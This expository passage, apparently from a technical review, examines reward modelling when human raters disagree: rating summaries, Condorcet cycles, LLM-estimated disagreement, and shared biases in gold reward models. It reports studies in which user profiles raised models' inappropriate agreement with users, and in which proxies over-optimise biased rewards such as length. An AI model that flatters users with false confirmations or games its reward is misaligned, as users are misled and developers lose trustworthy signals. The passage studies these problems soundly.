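When raters sincerely disagree, a developer still has to turn their ratings into a reward. The common ways to summarize ratings differ in how much weight they give to raters in the minority. The table shows four of these summaries for the divisive joke, the dull answer, a more popular joke and an answer that everyone finds fairly good.

| Ratings | Mean | Median | Largest peak | 5% quantile |
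|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive joke: 60% give 0, 40% give 4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dull answer: 40% give 1, 60% give 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Popular joke: 10% give 0, 90% give 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fairly good answer: everyone gives 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The popular joke ranks first by mean, median and largest peak, but ties for last by 5% quantile. If the 10% who hate it came to love it, its mean would rise by 0.4 and its 5% quantile by 4, while its median and largest peak would not change.

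The mean weights each group by its size, and a strong dislike can outweigh a mild liking. Using it assumes that one person's 4 is worth as much as another's. The median does not reflect how strongly a minority feels. The largest peak can misrepresent the majority. For example, if 40% of people give an answer a 4, 30% give it a 1 and 30% give it a 0, the peak is at 4 although most people dislike the answer. With a low quantile, any group larger than the chosen percentage can veto an answer.

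No statistical test can determine whether a low quantile, the largest peak, or some other summary of preferences is right, because they correspond to different moral questions. A low quantile is more suitable for judging a recipe that omits an allergy warning than a joke, because the recipe could badly harm a few people. A developer who uses a Cauchy loss to handle noise is also roughly choosing the largest peak, and so deciding, perhaps unintentionally, how to treat minorities.

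### Disagreements that no single score can represent

Sometimes every possible ranking of the answers contradicts what a majority of raters prefer on at least one pair. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Social-choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. Whichever answer a reward model ranks first, there is another answer that two-thirds of raters prefer to it.

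Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, examine how such cycles interact with the network. A reward model computes an answer's score from a vector $\phi$, so two answers with the same vector must get the same score. Let $\bar p$ be the true share of raters who prefer one answer to another, and let $\tilde p_\phi$ be the average of that share over all pairs that the vectors cannot tell apart. If $F(\Delta)$ is the reward model's predicted share, its expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by exactly

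$$\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p_\phi)\;+\;\mathbb E\,\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p_\phi\,\|\,F(\Delta)).$$

The first term, the embedding loss, measures what the vectors leave out. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any single score.

In the three-answer cycle, suppose the network gives A and C the same vector. The averages $\tilde p_\phi$ are then all 50%, which equal scores fit perfectly, so the agreement loss is zero. The embedding loss is 0.057 for each comparison of two different answers. If the network learns to give A and C different vectors, the embedding loss falls to zero. The best scores are still equal, but the agreement loss rises to 0.057 because the averages now reflect the cycle.

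Dong and colleagues prove that, as a representation gets finer, the lower bound on the embedding loss falls and the lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They tested this on artificial data and on human preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. Both terms moved as predicted, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

The intermediate optimum in the experiments probably comes from how the researchers fitted the scores, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer a cruder network. A finer representation that keeps all the old distinctions can always reproduce the old scores, so with unlimited data and perfect fitting, the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. In the example above, it stays at 0.057. It is safer to conclude that a larger network cannot remove a real conflict between raters. A heavy-tailed link cannot remove it either, because score differences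 around a cycle add up to zero whatever the link.

### Estimating disagreement with a language model

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, try to make a single score reflect how divided people are when each pair has only one label. They asked Llama 3 70B for ten judgements of each pair and used the split to set a margin $m$. A 10–0 split gives $m=1$, an 8–2 split gives 0.6 and a 5–5 split gives 0. The loss for a chosen answer that leads by $\Delta$ is

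$$\log\left(1+e^{-(\Delta-m)}\right),$$

so training asks for a larger lead on pairs where the ten judgements agree.

They tested this regularisation on 150 pairs. Three annotators estimated how ten people would divide over each pair, and the researchers correlated these estimates with the reward model's predictions. The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on the 106 pairs whose prompt had several acceptable answers, and barely changed (0.802 to 0.799) on the 44 pairs with one correct answer. The gain is small for a test of this size, and the predictions were compared with three people's guesses about public opinion rather than with poll results.

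Ten judgements from one model are also a doubtful substitute for ten people. Ni and colleagues tested how well language models predict disagreement among human annotators. In 95% of their comparisons, having a model estimate what share of people would choose a label tracked the amount of disagreement better than repeatedly sampling the model's own judgement. Padmakumar and colleagues' method is closer to repeated sampling. Where people were most divided, models trained to reason on problems with verifiable answers matched the human split more closely than the corresponding ordinary chat models in only 18% of comparisons. This is a reason to be cautious about using reasoning models to label subjective prompts.

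Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method in effect takes a majority vote and does not settle how to represent minorities fairly. They also question whether a developer needs to combine everyone's preferences at all.

### Does a system have to choose one answer?

One reply to all this is that a chatbot has to respond. If a user asks for a political joke, the chatbot must pick one, and any rule for picking it ranks the candidates. With a two-peaked distribution, it still has to make that choice, only later.

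But the system could give different users different answers. The blunt joke and the dull answer each average 1.6 when everyone gets the same one. If the system could find out who enjoys blunt humour, and both groups rate the dull answer equally, telling the joke only to the 40% who like it and giving everyone else the dull answer would raise the average to 2.56. The system could ask the user what kind of humour she enjoys, infer it from her earlier choices, or offer both answers.

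Each option has drawbacks. Asking questions takes up the user's time, and a system that abstains from every contested request is not very useful. Adapting to users can also make a shared error worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before her question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A model can use a profile to choose a joke the user will like, but it can also use it to infer which false claims she would like to hear confirmed.

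Adapting answers to the user therefore suits differences of taste but not differences over facts. A user who believes that Lyon is the capital of France should get the same answer as everyone else. The developer has to know why raters disagreed to apply this rule, and cannot learn that from the shape of their ratings.

### What a gold reward model can miss

Gao and colleagues used a larger "gold" reward model in place of people. Such a model is usually trained on human preferences, so it can contain the same errors as the raters. If the gold score is $V+B$, where $V$ is true value and $B$ is the raters' shared bias, then a proxy trained on the gold model's labels has the score $V+B+X$, where $X$ is the proxy's additional error. The two scores differ only by $X$, so comparing them doesn't reveal $B$.

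Suppose padding lowers an answer's true value by 0.2 and adds 0.4 to the shared bias. The gold score then rises by 0.2, so the experiment counts the worse answer as an improvement. The measured curve would peak later than true quality, or might not fall at all. Gao and colleagues' result still shows how a proxy departs from a known target, but it is weaker evidence of how far a policy can safely optimise for what people want.

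Tests of finished reward models provide evidence that they share biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that every model it analysed, including ArmoRM, which Hong and colleagues used as their gold model, preferred the longer candidate in a test of utilitarian judgement. Each extra token raised the log-odds of preference by 0.07 to 0.14, so ten extra tokens would turn an even choice into a 67–80% preference. Adjusting for length hardly changed the models' accuracy, which suggests that ordinary accuracy scores would not expose the bias.

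Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten open reward models, including ArmoRM, URM and two versions of QRM. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary (at least 128,000) as the answer. The rankings differed widely. One model ranked "love" highest, while another from the same developer ranked "freedom" highest. Models built on the same base model tended to rank tokens more similarly, even after the researchers accounted for the models' benchmark rankings. Some models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", possibly because those words appear often in rejected answers.

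One-word answers are far from normal use, and Christian and colleagues did not use any of these models as a gold standard. Still, their results suggest that a gold model and a proxy with the same base may share errors that neither learned from preference labels, and that a different gold model might produce a different over-optimisation curve.

*Reward Bias Substitution* reviews studies which found that language-model judges also favour long answers, though not in the same way as people. Human raters who have a few minutes per answer miss the errors that Wen and colleagues studied. Using only questions with checkable answers avoids these problems but leaves out most open-ended tasks.

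Experimenters can study the effect of a shared error by adding it on purpose. They could take labels from a gold model, change some to favour the longer answer, train reward models on these labels with different losses, and score the resulting policies with the original gold model. Nishimori and colleagues tested symmetric losses with random flips, but these represent only the kind of error that robust losses handle best.
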